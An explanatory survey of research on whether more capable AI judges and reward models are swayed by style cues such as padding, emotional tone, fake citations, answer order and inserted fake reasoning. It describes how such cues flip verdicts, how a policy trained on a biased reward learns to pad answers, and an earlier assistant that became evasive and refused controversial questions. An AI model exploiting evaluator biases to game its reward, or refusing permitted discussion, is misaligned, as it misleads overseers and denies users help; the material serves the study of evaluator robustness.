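# Will Far More Capable AI Evaluators Judge Substance Over Style?

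## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to judge style over substance?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares answers, usually answers written by other AI models. In testing, developers use evaluators in place of paid human readers to decide which of several competing models did better. In training, they use an evaluator's verdicts to make a model produce some kinds of answer more often and others less. Both uses assume that verdicts depend on what an answer contains, but verdicts also depend on how the answer looks. Padding, an upset tone or an invented reference can reverse a verdict even though the answer still makes the same point.

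### Judges, reward models and the training loop

The simplest evaluator is a judge, an ordinary language model prompted to give a verdict. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known example from a chat benchmark called MT-Bench. The prompt contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain the verdict briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave almost the same prompt to seven judges, and padding still changed verdicts of the five newest.

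A reward model gives a number instead of a written verdict. To build one, developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single score, and train it on preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label on the one that a person or another model chose. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

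$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. An answer's chance of being preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the model until the chosen answers tend to outscore the rejected ones.

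A preference label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these labels are judgments rather than ground truth, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model fitted to many such labels will learn some of the labellers' preference for confidence along with their preference for correctness.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes runs of thousands or millions of batches, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. When people supply the preference labels, the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. With AI feedback, an AI evaluator labels the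 pairs instead, or scores the policy's answers directly, sometimes against a written checklist for each prompt.

An evaluator's misjudgement does more harm in training than in testing. A benchmark that favours bullet points ranks a few models wrongly, but a reward with the same bias trains a model to write them, even if no developer has noticed the bias. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

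### The same advice, written twice

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system for advice. A colleague gave a patient the wrong dose, the patient wasn't harmed, and the colleague has begged the nurse to keep quiet. One answer reads: "Report it. Nobody was hurt this time, but the next patient could be, and the ward can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. Tell your colleague first, so she has the chance to report it herself."

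A second answer cites a book that does not exist: "What a painful position to be in, and it speaks well of you that you are asking. I would gently encourage you to report it. Nobody was hurt this time, but the next patient could be, and the ward can't fix a problem it doesn't know about (Hartley, 2016, *Ethics on the Ward*, p. 88). Do tell your colleague first, so that she has the chance to report it herself."

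Both answers have the same substance because they recommend the same act, for the same reasons, with the same first step. Substance is whatever the task asks the evaluator to judge, such as whether advice is ethically sound, as in this case, whether a proof is correct, or whether a reply is harmful. The sympathy and the citation are style cues, which are features of presentation, like length and layout, that can change while the substance stays fixed. An evaluator might compare each answer with a third that advises the nurse to wait and see whether the mistake happens again. If it prefers the third answer to the plain one, but the warm answer to the third, it is deciding an ethical question by style. An evaluator's style sensitivity is how much its verdicts change when only a style cue changes.

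The line between style and substance depends on the task. If the question had been which answer would better support an anxious nurse, some of the warmth would count as substance. Lambert describes someone panicking about a presentation the next day who gets similar advice in two replies, one blunt and one kind. Many people would simply call the kind reply better. A citation can also count as substance, since a real source that supports the claim is evidence.

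### When a cue is a fault

Style often carries information. An answer may be longer because it covers a case that a shorter one missed, and a numbered list may be easier to follow because its author worked out the order of the steps. Lambert objects to the view that training on preferences teaches "just style", and cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places in a public ranking by human voters after such training. Its answers had grown longer in a way that helped readers.

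So an evaluator's preference for a cue proves little by itself. To find out when such a preference is a fault, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared evaluators' choices with people's on the same pairs of answers. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 queries to show more of the feature. They then had each rewrite rewritten to undo the change, and paired the two rewritten versions so that any quirk of the rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair. For four reward models and three prompted judges, the researchers measured skew, the share of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagreed with the human majority.

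The evaluators chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly chose it too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. On jargon and on vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The prompted judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people split about evenly.

Human agreement is a useful but loose check. People may like a list because it is quick to skim, which is a good reason to prefer it when the task is to be helpful but not when the task is to say which answer is true. Under a stricter standard, relying on a cue is a fault when the cue changes the verdict by more than it reveals about the substance. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 of 100 ordinary pairs. An evaluator that cannot follow the argument would do well to favor longer answers, but this habit misleads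 it when the extra length is padding. Controlled tests deliberately separate cues from quality, so they expose a reliance that accuracy on ordinary answers can hide. Training a policy can also weaken the correlation between length and quality, since padding an answer is easier than improving it.

### Counting changed verdicts

Asking an evaluator what swayed its verdict is unreliable. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) planted superficial cues, such as notes on where an answer came from, and found that judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue in their explanations. Researchers therefore change one cue, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes. For evaluators that give single scores, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the ideal as an equation in which a rewrite that keeps an answer's facts and logic should not change its expected score.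 In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Kumar (2026) also requires the judge's explanation to remain stable.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into CALM, a catalogue of twelve biases that later studies have reused.

| What changes | Biases in CALM | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of an answer | Verbosity, sentiment, authority | Padding, an angry tone, a fake citation |
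| The order, labels or notes around the answers | Position, compassion fade, bandwagon, distraction, diversity | The answers swap places; a note claims that 90% of people prefer one of them |
| The reasoning in an answer | Fallacy oversight | The steps become nonsense, the result stays |
| The judge's own part in the task | Chain of thought, self-enhancement, refinement awareness | The judge scores an answer that it wrote itself |

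The first row is style in the everyday sense. In fallacy oversight, unlike the rest, the substance gets worse, so a good judge should change its verdict.

For questions in mathematics and science, Ye and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, write two answers that both reached the right result, one clear and one muddled. The same model then rewrote one of the two to add a cue, such as an angry tone. One such rewrite, for an arithmetic problem about two cars, opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and reaches the same total as the original. Every rewrite had to stay correct and keep the original meaning as far as possible, while changing enough that it could affect the judge's verdict.

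Judges also change their minds for no reason, since many of them produce text with an element of chance. CALM therefore has the judge read each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt simply goes in again. The robustness rate is the share that stay the same when the cue goes in. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other to get what they call the excess:

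$$\text{excess} = \text{consistency rate} - \text{robustness rate}$$

Suppose an AI judge compares 100 pairs of answers to ethical dilemmas. When it judges the same pairs again, it repeats 90 of its verdicts, a consistency rate of 0.90. When one answer in each pair is given a warm tone, it repeats 74, a robustness rate of 0.74. The judge therefore changes 26 verdicts with the added tone and 10 without it, so the excess attributable to tone is 16 verdicts in 100, or 0.16.

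That figure is too low. Suppose the tone flips 20 of the 100 verdicts and chance independently flips 10 in every 100. Chance flips 2 of the 20 back, leaving 18, and flips 8 of the other 80. The observer counts 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected from chance, and reports an excess of 16, when the true effect is 20. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess never overstates the effect of a cue as long as chance flips verdicts on the altered prompts as often as on the repeated ones.

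Subtracting chance can change the ranking of evaluators. The same team that tested the seven judges also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Most of these models almost never change their verdict when given the same input again. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 judge in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate alone, but in only three after subtracting chance.

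Counting changed verdicts misses shifts in probability that leave the verdict the same. When a cue involved a citation, a tone, a claimed majority or the order of the answers, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. These shifts would still affect a policy trained on that probability.

An excess also depends on which pairs the evaluator judges. Among the decision models, about 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence flipped in most tests, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. The same evaluator will therefore look more robust on pairs with an obvious winner than on near ties.

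### Which answer carries the cue

The excess shows that a cue changes verdicts, but not in which direction. If a fake citation is added to the worse of two answers, a judge that dislikes citations will still choose the better one, more firmly than before, and pass the test. If the citation is added to the better answer instead, the same dislike can lead it to choose the worse one. A judge that likes citations fails only when the citation is on the worse answer. A test that adds the cue only to better answers, or only to worse ones, will therefore miss one of these two biases.

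Judges' measured accuracy can depend heavily on which answer contains a fake citation. Lukassen and colleagues report a median accuracy of 0.67 for five judges from 2026 on the original pairs. Accuracy rose to 0.89 when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 0.31 when the better answer had it. The rise doesn't show better judgment, because the judges' verdicts were following the citation. CALM pads only the worse answer, but it adds emotional tone to each answer in turn. Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy typically fell when the better answer was emotional and tended to rise when the worse one was.

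A judge that marks down an answer for a fake citation may be judging substance, though, since most accounts of substance include honesty. One of the generated references, for example, attributes a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela in a 1994 interview, and a judge may mark the answer down because it detected the fabrication. Angry rewrites raise a similar doubt because they can make an explanation harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues found that some emotional rewrites flipped nearly every judge and others almost none, and they concede that only human readers of the same items could tell whether the rewrites had changed more than the tone. Published excess figures for tone and citations therefore probably reflect some sound judgment as well as bias.

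Ethical questions make it harder to tell whether style has done harm. Anyone can measure whether a warm tone changes verdicts about the nurse, because the excess compares an evaluator with itself and needs no answer key. But to say whether the change did harm, someone must first decide which advice was better.

### What could happen as capability grows

By these measures, sensitivity to style might fall to zero in far more capable evaluators. Adding sympathy or a citation to the nurse's answer would then change no more verdicts than sending the same prompt again, regardless of which answer contained the addition. Sensitivity might instead fall for a while and then level off above zero, even as capability keeps increasing.

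The old cues could also stop working while new ones take over, such as the appearance of careful reasoning in a flawed argument. Existing tests are badly suited to detecting this shift, because an evaluator could score an excess of zero on every listed cue and still be swayed by an unlisted one. Lists of biases already change with the field. JudgeBiasBench, a catalogue from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), has twelve entries, as CALM does, but includes sycophancy, which CALM lacks.

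## Have evaluators become harder to sway as they have become more capable?

AI judges released in 2026 are much harder to sway with some cues than the judges of 2024 were, but they react at least as strongly to others. Developers can make an evaluator more capable by training a successor, building a larger version, or letting the model reason at length before its verdict. Researchers have tested all three methods, but so far mostly with static tests, where the answers are fixed and no policy has been trained to score well with the evaluator.

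### Two generations on the same prompts

Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges that Ye and colleagues had used in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. All seven received the same 972 original prompts and 13,251 altered ones. The table gives the excess for the main cues, in verdicts per 100.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
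|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| A note claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| The worse answer carries a famous model's name | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
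| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Early judges were best known for being swayed by the order of the answers, but order now has almost no effect. Famous names and claimed majorities have also lost most of their effect. When the claimed majority grew from 60% to 90%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness rate fell from 0.86 to 0.75, while the typical newer judge's fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

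Some of this improvement may come from evaluators following instructions better. Without the instruction to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, some of the old sensitivity might come back. Better instruction-following can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the prompt has no instruction about majorities.

The effect of padding has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded, whether it was the better or the worse of the two. Padding the worse answer barely affects the newer judges, but padding the better one lowers their median accuracy from 0.97 to 0.85, while it raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.86 to 0.95. Many human readers would also mark an answer down for padding, but these judges were told to disregard length, and the unpadded alternative was deliberately muddled.

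The effect of fake citations reversed in the same way, but earlier. Of the seven judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favours an answer with a fake citation. GPT-4o already chose an answer 13 or 14 percentage points less often when it had one. For the typical newer judge, the drop is 22 points when the citation is on the worse answer and 36 when it is on the better one. This shift may partly reflect sound judgment, since a more capable judge is probably more likely to know that a cited book doesn't exist. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real sources could show whether the newer judges detect fabrication or simply distrust references.

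Emotional tone has the largest effect, almost entirely when it is added to the better answer. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, sad or fearful tone changed at least three quarters of the typical newer judge's verdicts, and a cheerful tone changed 44%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same tones changed 1 or 2%. Tone had the least effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least accurate of the seven judges.

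These figures may overstate the harm, because the two answers differ only in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Still, the results provide no evidence that tone matters less than it did in 2024.

Whether judges have improved overall since GPT-4o depends on which tests are averaged. Over all twelve tests, the mean excess is 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median newer judge. Lukassen and colleagues added two of these tests, which put padding or a citation on the better answer, to the original catalogue. Without those two, GPT-4o stays at about 9 and the median newer judge falls to about 7.

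The comparison also can't show what caused the changes. Both older judges come from OpenAI, while the newer ones come from four companies. These companies have not published their training data and have disclosed only some of the models' sizes. Two of the newer judges also reason in private before answering, and the researchers set that reasoning to low effort.

Over shorter periods, a new release may bring no measurable gain. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models, from M2 to M2.7, on three sets of paired answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four.

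### Larger judges

Newer models are often larger as well, so comparing a newer model with a larger, older one helps separate the effect of newness from that of size. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes such a comparison. The developers' existing judge for comparing answers during training, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needed four computing nodes to run. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, matched or beat it on average on three benchmarks. The gap was widest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers substance to style.

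The larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one word, so by that measure the two are similar in size, and the comparison doesn't clearly show that generation matters more than size. The developers also tried Qwen3.5-35B, another newer model, but being newer did not make up for its small size of about 3 billion parameters in use at a time. It was the weakest judge on two of the three benchmarks, and it scored 44% on recognising equally good answers, against 76% for the old judge.

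Yang and colleagues varied size more directly, using four models of the same generation, Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a dataset consisting mostly of pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest model to 62% for the next and 68% for the largest. After a correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was statistically significant, both on LLMBar and on a sample of human votes from a public chatbot ranking. On the other two datasets, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest.

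The more accurate judges were also harder to sway. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The measured effect of a stock padding phrase fell from 0.547 to roughly 0.13. Across all eight judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of verdicts that changed with order.

We would expect this pattern if cues mostly affect close calls. As a judge gets better at telling good answers from bad ones, it has fewer close calls for a cue to decide, so it would become more robust even if its taste in style never changed. This improvement should slow once the judge is confident about most pairs, and it can't help on pairs that really are nearly equal.

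The evidence from safety judgments is less encouraging about larger models. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models of the 2024 generation which of two answers was safer, or whether they were tied. The models came from five families, each with at least one larger and one smaller member. They judged answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets that present "chemtrails" as real, and the answer supplies them. The researchers added an opening apology saying that the chatbot could not respond, but left the tweets in place.

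They then asked the judges to compare each answer with a copy of it that had an apology added. A good judge should call this a tie, since the harmful content is identical, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. The paper's most striking figure, that an apology can skew preferences by up to 98%, comes from this test. The test measures how consistent a preference is but gives little indication of how strong it is, because even a faint preference for apologies can decide every comparison when the answers are otherwise identical.

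In a second test, closer to normal use, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added apologies to all the answers from one of them. That model's win rate shifted by at most 15 percentage points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but that is still enough to reverse a close safety comparison. The order of the answers mattered even more, with shifts of up to 29 points.

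In this more realistic test, the benefit of size depended on the cue. The larger model was less sensitive to apologies in four of the five families. It was less sensitive to the order of the answers in the Claude and GPT-4 families, but more sensitive in the Llama, Command R and Mistral families. Padding had little effect on judges of any size. A fake source didn't help an answer with any judge and hurt it with about half, which agrees with GPT-4o's reaction in the later tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Larger models usually agreed more with human annotators, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that models that agreed more were not reliably more robust.

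Developers can also spend extra computing power on more judges instead of a bigger one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a jury of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The jury was more robust than most single judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it. Repeated votes from a single model help much less. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46% to 48%, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

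### Judges that reason before the verdict

Reasoning evaluators write out an extended analysis before they choose. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched on or off, so researchers can isolate its effect. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models this way. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and less than doubled the computation. Showing the model seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times as much computation as the plain prompt.

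Reasoning also made this judge more consistent under every cue tested. When the answers swapped places, it kept 91% of its verdicts with reasoning and 83% without. It kept 92% and 87% when told that a majority favored an answer, and 83% and 74% when an answer was padded. The smallest gain, 2 points, came when a note named the supposed author of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

The 0.6-billion-parameter model, however, gained almost nothing from reasoning on the hardest chat comparisons, where its accuracy stayed below 50%. On safety questions, a detailed checklist helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than reasoning did. The padding test lengthened only the worse answer, so it shows that reasoning helps a small judge resist padding, but it could not have revealed a tendency to penalize good answers for padding.

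Larger reasoning models gave mixed results. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, and Llama 3.3 with a version that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. The judges chose between answers to open-ended requests and answered factual multiple-choice questions. On the factual questions, R1 was usually both more accurate and more stable than V3.

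Reasoning protected evaluators much less on open-ended requests. In the dataset with the largest effects, a note that most people preferred the worse answer cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% and V3's from 70% to 25%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, fell only from 76% to 65%, so model family mattered more than reasoning in this case.

R1 showed a new weakness in the same experiments. It preferred whichever answer came last. The researchers suspected that it treated the earlier text as a train of thought and the later text as its conclusion. To check, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and R1 chose the second answer more often. They named this superficial reflection bias.

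Reasoning is probably not the cause, because V3 leaned even more heavily towards the last answer than R1 did. On one dataset, V3's accuracy was 93% when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for R1. Later results don't show that reasoning models are easier to sway either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested the same phrase with the better answer first. R1 changed 11% of its originally correct verdicts, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 9%, and Kimi-K2, which does not reason at length, also 9%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning, changed 34%. DeepSeek's training data may be a better explanation, as Wang and colleagues also suggest.

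Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test of this idea in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They gave 17 models two kinds of fake reasoning. Some prompts contained only a short phrase between the answers, such as "Let me think." Others ended with an argument for the wrong answer, either a single sentence or a chain of steps.

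The short phrases lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in the worst cases on open-ended requests, and by 2 to 9% on factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65% on the open-ended requests. Reasoning models kept their original verdict about 10% less often than ordinary models. Arguments for the wrong answer were more effective when they were brief. On open-ended requests, reasoning models kept 40% of their verdicts after a short, confident endorsement and 60% after a longer passage that imitated self-checking. On factual questions, these arguments affected reasoning models less than ordinary models.

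In this follow-up, Qwen2.5 models became steadily more robust from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while reasoning models in the DeepSeek-R1 series improved little from 7 to 70 billion. One R1 model with 32 billion parameters was about as accurate as its Qwen2.5 counterpart but kept roughly 15% fewer of its verdicts. But GPT-5, also a reasoning model and one of the newest models tested, was among the most robust. The weakness therefore seems to come from particular ways of training models to reason, and later developers may have reduced it.

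All of these studies compare models with and without reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested instead whether bias falls as a model reasons for longer. Seven models answered 30 short management scenarios, each in a plain version and in one with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. The limit on their reasoning varied, up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 12,350 calls to the models, Kraishan found no reliable sign that more reasoning made any of them less sensitive to these features.

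The scenarios ask for decisions, so they give only indirect evidence of how a judge would compare two answers. The token limits also controlled the amount of reasoning poorly. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under every limit above zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit. Kraishan recorded the tokens each call actually used and based the analysis on those counts, which makes the result more trustworthy, but it covers only reasoning of up to about 3,400 tokens.

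Kraishan also found a reversal similar to those over padding and citations. The models' estimates shifted towards irrelevant numbers, as people's do, but framing a choice as a gain or a loss reliably shifted their choices in the opposite direction from people's. Kraishan suggests, tentatively, that training against human-like biases may have overcorrected the models. Similarly, training a judge too hard against wordiness could make it mark down good answers for being long. Nobody has shown that this happened to the judges of 2026, but it would fit their results.

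### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which answer the cue is added to. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that emotional tone turned only 3 to 8% of originally correct verdicts into wrong ones among its four strongest prompted judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2). Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 with newer models. The two results are consistent because the first paper's benchmark adds emotion only to the worse answer, where the newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study also hardly reacted to it.

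The findings on length still conflict after allowing for placement. When the worse answer was made longer, o4-mini lost 31% of its correct verdicts in the benchmark and R1 lost 23%, whereas the 2026 judges changed at most 3 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. The later models may be better, but the tasks also differ. The benchmark uses open-ended requests, where extra detail can be mistaken for helpfulness, while Lukassen and colleagues padded answers to mathematics and science questions, where that mistake is less likely.

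In most tests, "authority" means a reference attached to an answer, but Wang and colleagues' first study used statements that lent authority to a wrong answer. The results were opposite on its two kinds of task. On one set of open-ended requests, the statements raised R1's accuracy from 68% to 81%, so they seem to have made the wrong answers less attractive. On history questions, they lowered it from 69% to 52%. The researchers interpret R1's written reasoning as showing that it defers to a supposed expert when it is unsure of the facts. If they are right, greater knowledge should reduce this kind of deference, at least on questions whose answers the judge can work out for itself. It is unclear whether the nurse's question about the wrong dose is one of these.

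Chance may explain some of the apparent harm from reasoning. Both studies by Wang and colleagues ran their models at a setting that adds randomness, and neither subtracted the verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. Reasoning models might vary more from one run to the next, which would make them look easier to sway. Chance is less likely to explain a large fall in accuracy such as o1's.

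The benchmark probably makes strong judges look somewhat more robust than they are, because of how its test items were selected. To make sure that rewriting had not changed which answer was better, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge most of the rewritten pairs again, and they dropped every pair on which it no longer agreed with the human preference. This removed rewrites that really changed the quality of an answer, but also any that merely misled Gemini. Capable judges often make mistakes on the same prompts, so some of the dropped pairs would probably have misled other strong judges too.

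Even so, it shows substantial progress since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 35% of its correct verdicts across all twelve cues. The four strongest prompted judges lost 10 to 12%. The improvement looks larger after counting the wrong verdicts that the cues happened to correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of 22 correct verdicts per 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 384 and 291 times, a net loss of 2 per 100. Reasoning helped on average, but Kimi-K2 came close to the reasoning models without it.

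Across these studies, the influence of answer order, famous names and claimed majorities has declined most clearly, especially among the 2026 models. Judges have gone from rewarding padding and fake citations to marking them down. Emotional tone still changes many verdicts, although unclear rewriting may explain part of that. Attractive formatting also remains a problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 41% of its correct verdicts because of it, and the four stronger judges lost between 12 and 22%. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so there is no comparable figure for the 2026 judges.

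An evaluator's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it will resist these cues. Two reward models in the benchmark were built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and both chose the better answer in 83% of the original pairs. After the researchers added the cues, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* attributes the smaller loss to a larger and more carefully filtered set of preference data.

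## Why might a far more capable evaluator judge like an expert?

Readers often fall back on style when they can't check an answer. If AI evaluators do the same, those that can check the answer should rely on style less, so style sensitivity should decrease as capability grows. We call this the discernment argument.

### Style as a shortcut

Chaiken (1980) contrasted people who judge a persuasive message by working through its arguments with people who save effort by relying on something easier to see, such as who sent it. Knowledge seems to influence which approach people take. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) found that when readers could recall relevant facts and experiences, the quality of a message's arguments largely determined whether it persuaded them.

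Suppose an evaluator must choose between two solutions to an algebra problem, one neat and one messy. A weak evaluator that can't follow the algebra past three lines can reasonably guess that the neat one is right, because careful solvers tend to write neatly. A strong evaluator can solve the problem itself and find the wrong step. After that, the layout provides no further evidence about which solution is correct.

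A far more capable evaluator would also have advantages over any human expert. People take shortcuts partly to save effort, but developers can pay for enough computation for the evaluator to check every step of every answer. It would know many fields rather than the one or two a human expert usually knows. It could restate both answers in the same plain style and compare the restatements. It would also be better at following an instruction to ignore length, which requires telling padding from content.

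*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* treats ignorance and bias as separate failures. A judge makes a "judgment error" when it lacks the knowledge to see which answer is better. For example, it may not notice that an answer misunderstands "I just kept the ice there", a play on "breaking the ice". A judge shows "judgment bias" when an irrelevant feature changes its verdict even though the quality of the answers stays the same. According to the discernment argument, ignorance helps cause bias, so an evaluator that makes fewer errors will also rely less on irrelevant features. Jayarao and colleagues explained their results similarly, suggesting that reasoning helps a judge ignore the length and order of answers and focus on their content.

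### The early finding on harm

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign that AI judgment of ethical substance improves with capability. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, using AI feedback guided by about ten written principles. They first tested whether language models could do the evaluator's job, using 438 conversations that each ended in two possible answers. The model had to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless one. Models already scored well over 90% on 221 older conversations, so the team wrote the other 217 to be harder.

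Larger models chose the better answer more often, and they improved significantly when they wrote out their reasoning. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The test measured accuracy without varying style separately, so a model could have scored well partly by recognising the tone of a typical harmless answer. That was more difficult on some of the harder items, where the worse answer was evasive, which can sound safe, and the better one was both harmless and helpful. In its previous project, the team had seen human raters reward evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions.

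Later models were much more capable, but such traps still misled them. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, judged harmful answers more favorably when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to them.

Evidence on moral reasoning is also mixed. *MoReBench* (2025) graded the reasoning that models wrote out while considering moral questions. On its regular version, the largest model in a family did not score highest, and results on popular tests of user preference, mathematics and coding did not predict a model's score. One possible reason is that larger models reason more internally and so write down less of their reasoning to be graded.

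*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed this benchmark and attributed part of the models' poor performance to the wording and coverage of its grading rubrics. It concluded that current models can identify the morally relevant facts in a structured dilemma and weigh them reasonably, but warned that a model could do this well and still be swayed by irrelevant framing. The early finding has held up fairly well as a claim about moral analysis, but it was never strong evidence about style.

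### How much should style count?

A simple model makes the discernment argument more precise. It is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose that the quality of answers, $q$, has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The evaluator cannot observe $q$ directly. It has a reading of the substance, $x$, which equals $q$ plus noise with variance $s^2$. It also sees a style cue, $z$, such as length, which has an average of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$ with quality. If all these quantities follow normal distributions and the noise is independent of the cue, the best estimate of quality is

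$$\hat{q} = w_x x + w_z z, \quad w_x = \frac{1/s^2}{1/s^2 + 1/(1-r^2)}, \quad w_z = \frac{r/(1-r^2)}{1/s^2 + 1/(1-r^2)}$$

The term $1/s^2$ measures how precise the evaluator's reading is. As it grows, the weight on substance, $w_x$, approaches 1 and the weight on style, $w_z$, approaches 0. An evaluator that cannot read the substance at all should give style a weight of $r$.

The table shows the model's results when style is a moderately good guide, with $r = 0.5$. The last column is the model's version of the excess. It assumes that the evaluator compares two randomly chosen answers, and that someone then raises the cue in one of them by one standard deviation without changing how the evaluator reads the substance.

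| Noise in the reading ($s^2$) | Correlation between reading and quality | Weight on style | Verdicts changed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 2 |

In the first row, the evaluator's own reading is a slightly worse guide to quality than style is, so it makes sense to rely on style. In the last row, style has almost no influence. But the weight on style reaches zero only when the evaluator's reading is perfect, so even a very discerning evaluator could fail the apology test, in which both answers have the same substance.

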